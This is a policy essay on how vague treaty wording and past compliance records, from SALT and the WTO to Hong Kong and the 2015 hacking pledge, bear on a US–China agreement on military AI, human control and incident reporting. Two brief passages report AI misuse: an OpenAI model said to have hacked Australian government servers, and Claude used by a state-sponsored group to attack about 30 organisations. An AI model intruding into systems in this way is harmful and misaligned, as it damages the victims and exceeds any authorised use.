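The Soviet Union secretly broke the biological weapons ban. But a government can sometimes gain much of what an agreement was meant to deny it without breaking the agreement, so it may not need to hide what it is doing. Better satellites or inspectors would be little help to the other side, since they would only confirm conduct that the wording allows.

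### The "heavy" missile

In 1972 American negotiators wanted to stop the Soviet Union from adding to its force of about 300 very large missiles, the SS-9s. Under the SALT I interim agreement, neither country could convert a launcher for a light missile into one for a heavy missile, but they never agreed on what "heavy" meant. On the last day of the talks the Americans stated for the record that they would treat a missile as heavy if its volume was "significantly greater" than that of the largest light missile then in service. The Soviet delegation made clear that it did not accept this definition, according to a State Department report printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979).

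The Soviet Union then began replacing some of its SS-11s, which were light missiles, with the much bigger SS-19, which carried six warheads. Washington raised the matter in early 1975 in the Standing Consultative Commission, a private US–Soviet body for questions about compliance. American officials could only stress how much the distinction between light and heavy missiles mattered to them, because they had concluded that the SS-19 was not a violation. The 1979 SALT II treaty finally defined heavy missiles by their weight at launch and the weight they could carry, and set the limit at the SS-19, the heaviest light missile then deployed.

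The same negotiators had been more careful about silos. They agreed in 1972 that neither side would "significantly" increase the dimensions of its silos, and defined a significant increase as more than 10 to 15 per cent. This still left room for argument, because a silo 15 per cent wider has 32 per cent more volume, while one 15 per cent wider and 15 per cent deeper has 52 per cent more. SALT II limited the increase in volume to 32 per cent.

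Critics of détente thought that Moscow had left the terms undefined on purpose, and the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* attributes the gaps to Soviet strategic interests, not to accident or misunderstanding. That is probably right about the term "heavy", but Moscow did not deceive anyone, since it openly refused the American definition and Nixon signed anyway.

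A definition that only one side accepts may reassure that side's legislators, but it does not bind the other. Moscow also tried this, declaring that if America's NATO allies acquired more modern missile submarines, the Soviet Union could add to its own, according to the Aerospace Corporation (2021). Washington rejected the declaration.

Scott Bessent's televised account of the Shenzhen agreement on military AI resembles the unilateral American statements of 1972, because Beijing has not publicly adopted his wording. The Americans knew in 1972 that the other side disagreed, but it is unclear whether Beijing accepts Bessent's account.

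### Human control and AI incidents

In Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (quoted in Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). Control could mean that a person weighs the evidence and decides, that a person approves a machine's recommendation, or only that a person has the power to stop it. An officer with three minutes to accept or reject a computer's advice might satisfy the promise while adding very little judgment.

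A Chinese scholar writing in China-US Focus worries that in a conventional war, a fast battlefield run with AI could outpace human commanders or "seduce" them into escalating an isolated incident. People would still formally be in control throughout.

Since 2019 the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security. According to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*, the American and Chinese teams decided to write separate glossaries so that each could see what the other meant. By October 2025 they still had no joint glossary. Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) adds that the Chinese experts had begun to spell out what "meaningful human control" requires, while the Americans did not use the phrase. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over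 the use of force", and what is appropriate depends on the circumstances. Each government could therefore believe that it was keeping a promise of human control while the other disagreed.

The word "incident" matters because the two countries agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026) reports that on the second day of Xi's visit to Washington, news broke that an OpenAI model had hacked into Australian government servers. Because the company was American and the victim Australian, Washington could reasonably say that it owed Beijing no notice, while Beijing could just as reasonably say that it wanted to hear about exactly this kind of event.

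Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* gives three clearer cases: an autonomous system that malfunctions, the theft and uncontrolled spread of an advanced model's weights, and a compromised system that attacks infrastructure in several countries. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes regular talks with a narrow scope, modeled on an existing arrangement between the two countries' militaries about encounters at sea.

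Even a good list of accidents would omit deliberate acts. If an intelligence agency sent AI agents into the other country's networks and they did what it wanted, the agency would call that an operation, not an accident. The American name for the channel leaves another gap because it refers to "SI incidents". A government that wanted to stay silent about an accident with ordinary software could read "super intelligence" in the researchers' narrow sense instead of Trump's broad one.

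### Rules that turn on purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention allows work on biological agents for peaceful and protective purposes, so the same work can be legal or illegal depending on why someone does it. The drafters could hardly have banned the agents altogether, since vaccine makers need them. The ban on weapons also depends on purpose, because it covers those designed to use the agents "for hostile purposes".

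The Soviet programme was illegal on any reading of the Biological Weapons Convention, but an American project is harder to judge. In 2001 the public learned that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb to find out how well it would work and how to defend against it. American officials had disagreed about whether the convention allowed this. A foreign government that found the bomb would have had only the CIA's word that its purpose was defensive.

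SALT I contained a smaller rule of the same type, under which each side promised not to use "deliberate concealment measures" that hindered the other from verifying compliance with satellites and other national technical means. From 1973 the United States put shelters of about 2,700 square feet over some Minuteman missile silos while it strengthened them. Earlier shelters had covered 700 square feet at most. Moscow complained that the larger shelters amounted to concealment. Washington replied that they only kept out the weather, but it cut their size by almost half in 1977 and stopped using them in May 1979. In SALT II the two governments agreed to ban any silo shelter that impeded verification, whatever its purpose.

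China's account of the September summit mentions jointly preventing "the misuse and abuse of AI", but whether a use counts as misuse can depend on its purpose. In November Bessent complained of "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, AsiaOne reported. Chinese officials could make the same complaint about an American model that found weaknesses in Chinese networks. Each side could describe its own work as defence, because a model that finds security flaws for engineers to repair can also find them for an attacker.

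The two governments could apply the SALT II remedy by basing the promise on what a system can do. For example, they could agree that no company may release a model that breaks into a specified test network without human help. The developers' intentions would then be irrelevant, but the two sides would still have to agree on the test.

### Xi's words on the Spratly Islands

Xi spoke at the White House with Barack Obama on 25 September 2015 about the artificial islands China was building in the Spratlys, a disputed group in the South China Sea. He said through an interpreter that China "does not intend to pursue militarization". China later put missiles and other military equipment on the islands, and American officials have often called this a broken promise.

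Xi's sentence was weaker than a promise because it described an intention, which a government can change. He did not define "militarization", and three months earlier his foreign ministry had said the construction would serve military defence as well as civilian needs. Chinese officials later argued that defensive equipment on what they regard as Chinese territory was not militarization.

That defence is weak. Xi was answering a well-known American worry about military bases, and he must have known how his audience would understand him. Listeners who rely on the natural meaning of a statement have some right to complain when the speaker falls back on the literal one. But the Obama administration could have asked Xi, then or in the following weeks, whether "militarization" included missiles and fighter aircraft, and even a refusal to answer would have been informative.

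According to the Chinese account of Xi's meeting with Trump in September 2026, the two countries "can continue their dialogue on AI", and "AI must be kept under human control". "Can" describes only a possibility. "Must" is stronger, but the sentence does not identify who has to keep AI under control, or which AI. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports the remark about dialogue as something Xi told Trump, which is safer than reporting it as a Chinese commitment.

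### Thresholds that catch only the other side

A numerical limit can be clear and still leave one party unconstrained. For example, James Lewis claims that China used to propose limits in conventional arms talks that covered American weapons but not its own, though he names no particular talks.

In 2018 China told a United Nations meeting that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons. It defined these as weapons that operate without human intervention at any stage, cannot be stopped once started, and teach themselves to exceed human expectations. The Center for a New American Security in Washington (CNAS, 2022) called this definition extraordinarily narrow. Few generals would want a weapon they could not switch off, so the ban would have required China to give up almost nothing. CNAS also found that retired Chinese officers regarded the Pentagon's AI principles as a bad-faith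 dodge.

Either government could seek AI limits that mainly restrict the other. Bessent thinks China's own chips are probably "many years behind" American ones, so a limit on the computation used to train a model could be set at a level only American companies would reach. A ban on publishing model weights would mainly affect China, whose models are almost all open, according to Brookings. Brookings warns that Beijing would see American pressure on this point as a backdoor attempt to hold China back.

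A compute threshold can also become outdated, even if both sides are honest. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers a US–China agreement under which each side would declare in advance any training run above a certain amount of computation. As training methods improve, a run below the threshold can produce a model that the threshold was meant to cover.

Suppose the threshold is 10^26 operations, the level at which Biden's 2023 order on AI required companies to report training runs, and efficiency triples every year. After two years, a run just under the threshold would match one that originally took 9 × 10^26 operations, and after three years, one that took 27 × 10^26. To keep covering the same capabilities, the threshold would have to fall by two thirds every year, reaching about 3.7 × 10^24 in the third. But Daley defends monitoring training compute because a very large run needs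 so many chips and so much power that it is hard to miss. Lowering the threshold would bring in smaller runs, which are easier to hide.

Developers can also improve a model after training by giving it more computation when it is used, for instance to reason for longer before it answers. Daley notes that this can add capabilities without a new training run. A company could therefore train below the threshold and use much more computation afterwards. Negotiators would also have to decide how to count a run divided among several companies or countries. Daley concludes that the quantity being monitored will have to change as the technology does. Unless the agreement provided for such changes in advance, each would need a new negotiation, which the government that benefited from the old threshold could delay.

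### One clause written twice

Bessent's loosest description of the Shenzhen agreement was that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A tighter version might read: "Neither government will let an AI system attack any target until an authorised officer has examined that target and ordered the attack." The table compares the two.

| Bessent's wording | What it permits | Tighter wording |
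|---|---|---|
| "should" | Treating the sentence as an aim | "will" |
| Nobody named as responsible | Arguing that a contractor or an allied militia is not covered | "Neither government will let" |
| "major military operation" | Calling a raid or a single strike minor | "attack any target" |
| "launched" | Human approval at the start, with AI choosing every later target | Approval before each attack |
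| "a human being" | A technician with no authority to refuse | "an authorised officer" |
| "involved" | Switching the system on, or receiving its reports | "has examined that target and ordered the attack" |

The tighter sentence would make it much easier to say what counts as a breach, though not to detect one. It would also be much harder to agree on. CNAS notes that automatic defences on warships already fire without waiting for a human decision, because an incoming missile may leave only seconds to respond. Both navies would want an exception for these defences. If the exception covered "defensive" weapons, the rule would once again depend on purpose. The negotiators could instead exempt weapons that fire only at incoming missiles, which is narrower and easier to check. They would also need to define whether "attack" includes damage to a computer network.

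### What vague wording is good for

If the Americans had insisted on a definition of "heavy" in 1972, they might have had no interim agreement. Vague wording also left the United States room to reinterpret its own commitments. In 1985 the Reagan administration decided that the ABM Treaty's ban on developing and testing space-based missile defences did not cover new technologies such as lasers, although it said it would keep to the stricter reading for the time being. Moscow wanted to confine research on these defences to the laboratory. The State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, which sets out Reagan's position, accuses the Soviets of trying to make the treaty "more restrictive than it is on its own terms". Both governments interpreted the treaty to suit their weapons programmes.

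Brookings makes the best case for loose understandings on AI. It argues that in 2024 neither Washington nor Beijing made its nuclear weapons policy depend on the other's. Each thought keeping humans in control was a good idea, and they negotiated only when and where to say so. If that is right, a precise definition would have added little, because neither side gave anything up in exchange for the other's word. Lonergan similarly treats the September dialogue and channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to reduce secrecy and misunderstanding.

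A vague promise becomes dangerous when one government interprets it strictly and stops valuable work as a result. If American companies took "human control" to mean that people must direct every stage of AI research, and Chinese companies took it to mean that someone can press a stop button, the Americans would fall behind even though China had not broken the agreement.

The Standing Consultative Commission offered a partial remedy. The CIA paper *SALT II* points out that no impartial judge had authority over the United States and the Soviet Union, and that verification was meant to secure the benefits of the agreement, not to win technical arguments. The commission took the same approach. In 1973 and 1974 American intelligence saw signs that a Soviet air-defence radar was tracking ballistic missiles, which might have been forbidden testing or a permitted way of measuring test flights. Moscow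 denied breaking the ABM Treaty, but the activity stopped soon after Washington raised it. In 1977 the Americans objected to a large net over a Soviet test silo. Moscow insisted that the rules did not apply, but later removed the net.

Neither case required anyone to prove a violation, and Moscow gave up little by settling them. The SS-19, by contrast, was a major weapons programme, and the commission could not undo it. The new AI dialogue could take up disputes in which the governments have less to lose, such as whether an event counted as an incident, but neither government has publicly assigned it that role.

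## China's record of keeping its commitments

Vague wording matters most when the other side tends to exploit it. Critics such as Dodge and Hochberg cite China's record on trade agreements as evidence that China does. Its defenders point to other promises, most of which it has kept.

China openly committed many of the breaches that critics cite, so they were not cheating. It publicly imposed a security law on Hong Kong, and it rejected an international ruling on the South China Sea the day the ruling came out. These cases are good evidence of how Beijing treats promises it no longer wants to keep, but weaker evidence that it would hide a breach.

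### Rules and rulings at the WTO

China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in December 2001 on stricter terms than most members. It agreed to abolish nearly all its export duties, to let market forces set prices, and to have state-owned companies buy and sell on commercial grounds. It also promised not to make foreign companies hand over technology in return for permission to invest.

The trade lawyer Simon Lester, in the International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *Does China Comply with Its WTO Obligations?* (2019), distinguishes between obeying WTO rulings and keeping WTO obligations in general, and thinks China does a reasonably good job of obeying rulings against it. The law professor Weihuan Zhou, in *The Impact of the WTO Dispute Settlement System on China*, counts 34 matters that other members had raised against China by October 2021. Of the 27 that were complete, China had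 settled 15 and carried out rulings in 12. Zhou finds one major failure, in which China kept its restrictions on who may import films and gave American films more access to its market as compensation.

China often complied late. The WTO does not make a losing government pay for past harm, so delay can be profitable. A dispute over charges on foreign car parts took about three and a half years, and by the time China dropped the charges, its car industry was the second largest in the world. China imposed duties on American chicken in 2010 and kept them until February 2018, although Zhou counts that case as one of compliance. China removed its export limits on raw materials and rare earths after losing cases over them, but in 2016 the United States and the European Union challenged similar limits on other materials. Zhou adds that the United States and the European Union have used the same loopholes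 even more often than China has.

In *Paper Compliance*, Webster (2013) accepts that China has a strong record of carrying out rulings and has reformed its laws to do so, but objects that changing a law doesn't guarantee that officials will change what they do. The dispute over payment cards supports his objection. The United States won a WTO case over China's restrictions on foreign card companies, and China revised its regulations, but in 2020 the United States was still negotiating over the same market. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 and China* (2026), China then promised to review applications from Visa, Mastercard and American Express, but did not promise to license them. It also kept requiring foreign card companies to have a Chinese partner.

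Zhou, who is much more favourable to China, concedes that outsiders struggle to see how its officials use their discretion. In 2020 China reportedly restricted imports of Australian coal through informal instructions to state-owned importers, so Australia had no published measure to challenge. An informal instruction to an AI company would be just as hard for another government to find.

The wider American complaint is mostly about China's economic model. Katherine Tai, Joe Biden's trade representative, said that China's state-directed economy "runs counter to the norms and principles embodied in the WTO", according to a 2025 press release from the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR). *China, Not U.S., Is Pursuing Trade Decoupling, USTR Says*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, points out that another USTR report attributes most of the harm to this model rather than to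 China's "periodic non-compliance with existing WTO rules". Many governments hoped that WTO membership would turn China into an ordinary market economy, but China did not clearly promise that. Zhou notes that China's broad promises about prices and state-owned companies might support a legal challenge, but that no member had tried one.

### Purchases under the Phase One deal

In January 2020 Donald Trump and China's vice premier, Liu He, signed the Phase One trade agreement. China promised to buy at least $200 billion more American goods and services over two years than it would have at 2017 levels, for a total of $502.4 billion. The economist Chad Bown (2022) calculates in *China Bought None Of The Extra $200 Billion Of US Exports* that it bought $288.8 billion, or 57 per cent of that total. This was $13.6 billion less than it would have bought at 2017 levels.

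China bought 83 per cent of the promised farm goods but only 37 per cent of the energy and 18 per cent of the aircraft. Bown blames the pandemic for the collapse in tourism and business travel, and two Boeing crashes for much of the fall in aircraft sales. Some targets were unrealistic from the start. In January 2020 the American energy industry told the Trump administration that it could not produce enough to meet the energy targets. But the Congressional Research Service also blames Chinese decisions, including Beijing's efforts to find other suppliers of food and energy.

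Both countries publish trade statistics, so this breach was visible without inspectors. By June 2020 China's purchases stood at 54 per cent of the target for that date. The agreement allowed either side to retaliate after 90 days of failed talks, but the USTR did not open a formal investigation until October 2025, almost four years after the deadline and a week before the Busan summit. Beijing rejects the charge, and in February 2026 its commerce ministry told Washington not to "shift blame", according to *China dismisses US remarks on phase-one trade deal* (Wang, 2026), a report in the state-run China Daily.

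### The Busan truce

A year later, China's record on the trade deal that Trump and Xi made at Busan in October 2025 is similarly uneven. China is close to its target of 25 million tons of American soybeans for 2026. It is unlikely to buy the further $17 billion of farm goods that the White House announced in May as a Chinese commitment. *China Nears U.S. Soybean Target as Broader Farm Pledge Looks Doubtful* (Good, 2026) quotes Bloomberg as saying that Beijing never formally confirmed that figure. China now says further purchases depend on tariff cuts the two governments proposed in September.

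Rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics, are the larger dispute. Newsroom America (2026) reported an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, which found that American imports remain nearly 75 per cent below their level before China restricted exports. In September an American official told the Financial Times that China had met two thirds of its supply commitment, according to the Taiwanese news site Newtalk (2026). The figures differ partly because the first is measured against past trade and the second against China's commitment.

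The two governments also described the promise differently. After Busan, the White House announced that China would in effect lift the controls it had introduced in April 2025. China's commerce ministry promised only a one-year suspension of the much broader controls from that October. It has kept that promise, and this November it extended the suspension by two months, as AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports. Bessent still urged China to honour its commitments "fully and immediately", according to Gulf Times' *US urges China to meet rare earths, agriculture commitments* (2026).

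China gave way on rare earths when it lost at the WTO, but it is holding out now. Zhou thinks the earlier concession suited China's plans for its own industry. Since then, China has also learned how much pressure it can put on Washington by withholding the metals, and it introduced the 2025 controls during a tariff war.

### The South China Sea

In April 2012 the crew of a Philippine warship tried to arrest Chinese fishermen at Scarborough Shoal, about 120 nautical miles from the main Philippine island, and Chinese patrol ships blocked them. After two months of confrontation, American diplomats believed they had arranged for both sides to leave. The Philippine ships left, but the Chinese ships either stayed or soon came back, and China has controlled the shoal ever since. Beijing denied that it had agreed to withdraw. By some accounts, its negotiator had promised only to take the idea to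 her superiors.

The 2012 Scarborough Shoal standoff is the territorial case that most resembles cheating, because Manila withdrew its ships in the belief that Beijing would do the same. But no text of the arrangement has ever been published, and the Americans were relaying messages between two governments that were also talking through a Philippine senator, so an honest misunderstanding is possible. Misunderstanding became a much less plausible excuse once China learned what Manila thought the two sides had agreed to and still did not leave.

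Xi's 2015 remark about not pursuing "militarization" in the Spratly Islands was too vague to show that China broke a promise, but Foreign Minister Wang Yi made a clearer statement that August, when he announced that China had stopped creating new land there. The Pentagon later reported no substantial land reclamation in the Spratlys after 2015. By then China had created about 3,200 acres, enough for three long runways, and it went on to build hangars, radars and missile shelters on that land. China gave up almost nothing by keeping the promise because it had already finished dredging.

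The Philippines took its wider dispute with China to arbitration in 2013 under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which China had ratified in 1996. In July 2016 the tribunal found no legal basis for China's claim to historic rights over resources across most of the South China Sea. It also found that China had broken the convention by building an artificial island on Mischief Reef, inside the Philippines' economic zone, and by keeping Filipino fishermen away from Scarborough Shoal. It did not rule on who owned the shoal.

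China took no part in the South China Sea arbitration and declared the award "null and void". It argued that the dispute was about sovereignty over land, which the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea does not cover, and that in 2006 it had opted out of compulsory arbitration over sea boundaries. The tribunal rejected both arguments. China's position is weak, because the convention lets a tribunal decide whether it has jurisdiction and makes its award binding. However, the convention has no means of enforcing an award, and China's refusal has mainly hurt its reputation.

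China can still keep narrow agreements in the South China Sea. In July 2024, China and the Philippines reached an understanding about Philippine supply trips to a warship that the Philippines had deliberately grounded on Second Thomas Shoal. The trips over the following months took place without the collisions and water cannon use of earlier ones. The two governments never published the text and disagreed about whether the Philippines had to notify China before each trip. The arrangement worked anyway, perhaps because neither had to give up its claim and both wanted to avoid a death that could draw in the United States.

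### Hong Kong

In the Joint Declaration of 1984, Britain agreed to return Hong Kong to China in 1997. China promised that for 50 years after the handover the territory would have a high degree of autonomy outside foreign affairs and defence, with its own legislature, independent courts, and freedoms of speech, press and assembly. The two governments registered the declaration with the United Nations as a treaty, but it provides for no court to settle disputes. A joint committee discussed how the two sides were carrying it out until the committee closed at the start of 2000.

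On 30 June 2020 China's national legislature imposed a security law on Hong Kong without a vote in the territory's legislature. The law sets penalties of up to life imprisonment for secession, subversion, terrorism and collusion with foreign forces. Hong Kong's leader chooses which judges may hear such cases, and mainland courts can take over some of them. In 2021 Beijing cut the directly elected seats in Hong Kong's legislature from 35 of 70 to 20 of 90. In November 2024 a Hong Kong court jailed 45 opposition figures over an unofficial primary election.

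Beijing says that national security in Hong Kong was always the central government's responsibility, and that the 2020 national security law restored order after the violent protests of 2019. It also denies that Britain has any right to supervise the territory. In 2017, a foreign ministry spokesman called the 1984 Sino-British Joint Declaration a historical document with no practical significance. Britain has said since 2021 that China is in "ongoing non-compliance" with the declaration. The UN Human Rights Committee, a body of independent experts, called in 2022 for Hong Kong to repeal the law.

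Britain has a much stronger case than China on whether Beijing has kept the Sino-British Joint Declaration. The declaration leaves defence to Beijing, and no government would accept that a treaty stopped it from punishing terrorism. But the declaration also promised Hong Kong independent courts and a free press, and the national security law has badly damaged both.

China kept the economic promises of the Sino-British Joint Declaration better than its political ones. Hong Kong still has its own currency, customs border and commercial law, which help China get foreign capital. China also tolerated considerable political opposition there for two decades. In 2003 the Hong Kong government withdrew a national security bill after about half a million people marched against it.

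### Commercial hacking

The closest precedent for an AI pledge is probably the promise that Barack Obama and Xi Jinping made in September 2015. They agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets to help its companies compete. They allowed ordinary spying to continue, and they created no way of checking compliance apart from regular talks between ministers. Washington had leverage because it had charged five Chinese army officers in 2014 with hacking American companies, and it was openly preparing sanctions in the weeks before Xi's visit.

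The American security company FireEye reported in June 2016 that network breaches by groups it linked to China had dropped by about 90 per cent in two years. But the drop had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. FireEye thought that American charges, public exposure and Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces had all contributed. It also said the remaining hackers were more careful, so part of the drop may have come from breaches going undetected. Another American firm, CrowdStrike, saw attempts to break into technology and drug companies within a day of the announcement.

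The evidence of a breach became much stronger in 2018. According to the Congressional Research Service, USTR concluded that year that China was using cyber intrusions to steal American trade secrets. In November Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said that China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement, although he thought it was hacking less than before 2015. In December American prosecutors charged two men with stealing data from technology companies on behalf of China's Ministry of State Security. Beijing denied the charges and called itself a victim of hacking.

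Some of this decline may reflect a shift of much of the work from the army to intelligence officers and their contractors. Relations were also worsening. By late 2018 the two countries were fighting a tariff war, and Beijing could no longer expect to gain much from good behaviour on hacking.

The wording of China's 2015 pledge makes later cases hard to judge. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025), Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told senators that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's model Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology, finance and manufacturing companies. Chhabra said the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The campaign broke the pledge if the hackers wanted secrets to pass to Chinese companies, but probably not if they wanted intelligence for the government.

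### Weapons

China joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, declared its former production sites, and has destroyed or converted all of them. International inspectors have visited Chinese chemical plants hundreds of times. The United States has raised concerns about Chinese research on toxins and drugs that could serve as weapons, and says it cannot certify that China fully complies. No member of the convention has demanded a challenge inspection, a surprise visit that could test such concerns. China also benefits from the convention, which obliges Japan to clean up the chemical weapons it left in China in 1945.

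China last announced a nuclear test in July 1996 and has observed a moratorium since then. It signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty that September but has never ratified it. In February 2026 American officials accused China of secretly conducting a small nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020, and China called the accusation false.

The organisation that runs the treaty's worldwide sensors found no event that day that it could identify as a nuclear test. One of its stations, in Kazakhstan, had recorded two very small tremors twelve seconds apart, but there was too little data to determine their cause. The network is designed to detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and the alleged test was well below that. There is therefore good evidence that China has carried out no large test for 30 years, but the evidence on very small tests is inconclusive.

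In a less famous promise, China assured the United States in 1997 that it would start no new nuclear cooperation with Iran, and it dropped plans to supply the country with a uranium processing plant. In return, Bill Clinton let an agreement on American nuclear exports to China take effect. China largely kept its word, although Iran later built the plant itself with the help of Chinese designs. Beijing had made the promise privately to one president, and it lasted because it brought China something it wanted.

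### Drug ingredients

Xi agreed in December 2018 to control the whole class of fentanyl drugs, the synthetic opioids behind most American overdose deaths. The rule took effect the following May, and shipments of finished fentanyl from China to the United States fell steeply. Traffickers then sent the ingredients to Mexico, where criminal groups made the drug. China had kept its promise, but the promise did not cover those ingredients.

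China then used further cooperation as a bargaining tool. It suspended drug talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. It resumed them after the Woodside summit in 2023, placed controls on three more ingredients in 2024, and restricted exports of 13 chemicals to North America after the Busan summit. A House committee investigated and concluded in 2024 that China had been giving tax rebates to exporters of some of the same chemicals. Beijing denied this.

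### What the kept promises have in common

The table sets out the main cases.

| Promise | Could outsiders see a breach? | Did Beijing treat it as a matter of sovereignty? | What it stood to gain by complying | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WTO rulings | Usually | Rarely | Avoiding retaliation; support for its own reforms | Mostly kept, often late |
| Phase One purchases | Yes, within months | No | An end to rising tariffs | 57 per cent of the target |
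| Scarborough Shoal, 2012 | Yes | Yes | Little | Denied |
| 2016 tribunal award | Yes | Yes | Reputation | Openly rejected |
| Hong Kong's political freedoms | Yes | Yes | Reputation and some investment | Openly overridden |
| Commercial hacking | Partly | No | Avoiding sanctions | Fewer intrusions, then renewed theft |
| Chemical weapons | Mostly | No | Japanese clean-up; trade in chemicals | Largely kept, with American doubts |
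| Nuclear tests | Yes, except very small ones | No | Rivals' restraint | No large test since 1996 |
| Nuclear aid to Iran | Partly | No | American nuclear technology | Largely kept |
| Fentanyl controls | Partly | No | Lower tariffs and better relations | Kept, with interruptions |

The clearest difference between the cases is whether sovereignty was at stake. China openly defied outsiders over Hong Kong and the tribunal's award, and it gave up nothing at Scarborough Shoal. But in all three cases the other side also had little leverage, and China would have had to make a large concession. Ten cases are too few to tell whether sovereignty, leverage or the size of the concession mattered most.

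Verification did not prevent the worst breaches, which happened even though anyone could read the Hong Kong national security law or photograph the islands in the South China Sea. Visibility seems to matter when it is tied to a penalty, as when the WTO authorises a government that wins a dispute to retaliate. China's shortfall in its Phase One purchases was also visible, but China faced no new penalty for it.

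China's good results also call for caution because a promise is easier to keep when it requires little sacrifice. Zhou argues that China considered whether each WTO ruling fitted its own economic plans, and many did. Governments also tend to sign promises that they already expect to keep. A record of keeping such promises is reassuring, but it is poor evidence that the same government would give up something it badly wanted.

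### A biased sample

China's critics and defenders choose different cases. USTR reports to Congress each year on China's WTO compliance, which leads it to collect complaints. Since 2023, China's commerce ministry has published its own yearly report on American breaches (MOFCOM 2025). The ministry can also cite many American withdrawals from agreements. CSIS's *How Influential is China in the World Trade Organization?* describes China's record on WTO rulings as "mixed", which is fairer than either government's account.

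Zhou's sample is biased in China's favour. It contains only measures that another member could identify and thought worth challenging, so the informal restrictions on Australian coal would never appear in it. The territorial examples that critics usually cite have the opposite bias, because quiet borders attract little attention. The political scientist M. Taylor Fravel counted 23 territorial disputes involving China since 1949 and found that Beijing had offered compromises in 17, mostly on land borders with countries such as Russia and Kazakhstan. No list of known cases can include cheating that stayed secret, which is the kind of breach that matters most to the argument about AI.

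### What the record predicts for AI

A government's conduct in one field is a reasonable guide to its conduct in another only where its incentives are similar. Beijing's conduct in Hong Kong is therefore a poor guide to how it would treat an AI agreement, except as evidence that it will override a formal treaty when it thinks the Communist Party's authority is at stake. It might see foreign inspectors inside Chinese AI companies as a threat to that authority.

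A limit on AI development would look much more like the hacking pledge. The forbidden work would be hidden and commercially valuable, contractors and companies could do it at a distance from the state, and whether work was forbidden might depend on its purpose. Judging by the hacking pledge, China might comply at first, but its compliance would weaken over two or three years if Washington no longer had anything to offer or threaten. American restrictions on advanced chips would give Washington leverage only if Beijing believed that keeping the promise would ease them or that breaking it would tighten them. If Washington means to tighten them regardless, China has less reason to comply.

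A pledge by China to prevent AI disasters that it also fears would be more like its commitments on chemical weapons or large nuclear tests. Even for those commitments, its record gives more confidence about conduct that sensors or inspectors can observe.

The September 2026 channel for AI incidents has more direct precedents. In April 2001, after an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter, Chinese officials did not take the American ambassador's calls for hours. In August 2022 China cancelled several military talks over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined his American counterpart's call. In July 2024 Beijing suspended talks on nuclear arms control over American weapons sales to Taiwan. China did all of this openly. The danger for the AI channel is that Beijing might stop answering during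 a quarrel about something else, when an unexplained AI incident would be most alarming.

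## The American record as Beijing sees it

Chinese officials can list promises that Washington has dropped, just as American critics list China's. Few of the American cases involve cheating, since the United States usually announced that it was leaving an agreement, gave the required notice and explained why. Beijing complains that American promises do not last, which makes them worth little to a government that must give something up in return.

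### Four agreements Washington left

George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 to build defences against missiles from countries such as North Korea. China was not a party to the treaty and had no say in the decision, but the treaty had protected it. China had only about 20 missiles that could reach the continental United States, and even a modest American shield might have stopped the few that survived a first strike.

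Donald Trump's withdrawal in August 2019 from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is easier to defend, because Russia was secretly breaking it. But Trump also wanted to match China, which had never joined. In 2017 the American commander in the Pacific told Congress that about 95 per cent of China's missiles would have violated the treaty. Sixteen days after leaving, the United States tested a land-based missile that the treaty would have banned.

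The American withdrawal from the 2015 Iran nuclear deal did the most damage to Washington's reputation in Beijing, because China had helped to negotiate the deal. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. It shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium abroad and filled the core of its reactor at Arak with concrete, and China and the United States jointly led the group redesigning that reactor. Trump pulled out in May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying. He then restored sanctions that also applied to foreign companies, and in 2019 Washington penalised two subsidiaries of the Chinese state shipping group COSCO over Iranian oil.

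The United States has left the Paris climate agreement twice. Barack Obama and Xi Jinping formally joined it together in Hangzhou in September 2016. Donald Trump took the United States out in November 2020, Joe Biden brought it back in three months later, and Trump took it out again in January 2026.

### Arms for Taiwan and inspections for germ weapons

China has a stronger claim that the United States broke its word over Taiwan. In a joint communiqué of August 1982, the United States said that its arms sales to the island would not exceed the level of recent years in quantity or quality, and that it "intends gradually to reduce" them. In 1992 George H. W. Bush approved the sale of 150 F-16 fighters. In December 2025 the Trump administration approved a package worth about $11 billion, several times the annual sales of the early 1980s even after adjusting for inflation.

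Washington has never renounced the communiqué. It argues that the promise depended on China's policy of seeking a peaceful settlement with Taiwan, and that China's military build-up changed the situation. American law has also required the government to supply Taiwan with defensive weapons since 1979. The communiqué does mention China's peaceful policy, which gives the argument some basis. But Ronald Reagan spelled out the condition that day in a secret memorandum, which Washington declassified only in 2019.

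Of the cases on the Chinese list, this comes closest to cheating. Reagan publicly promised restraint while privately recording a condition that Beijing had not accepted. The word "intends" gave Washington the same way out that Beijing later had when Xi said he did not intend to militarise the Spratly Islands.

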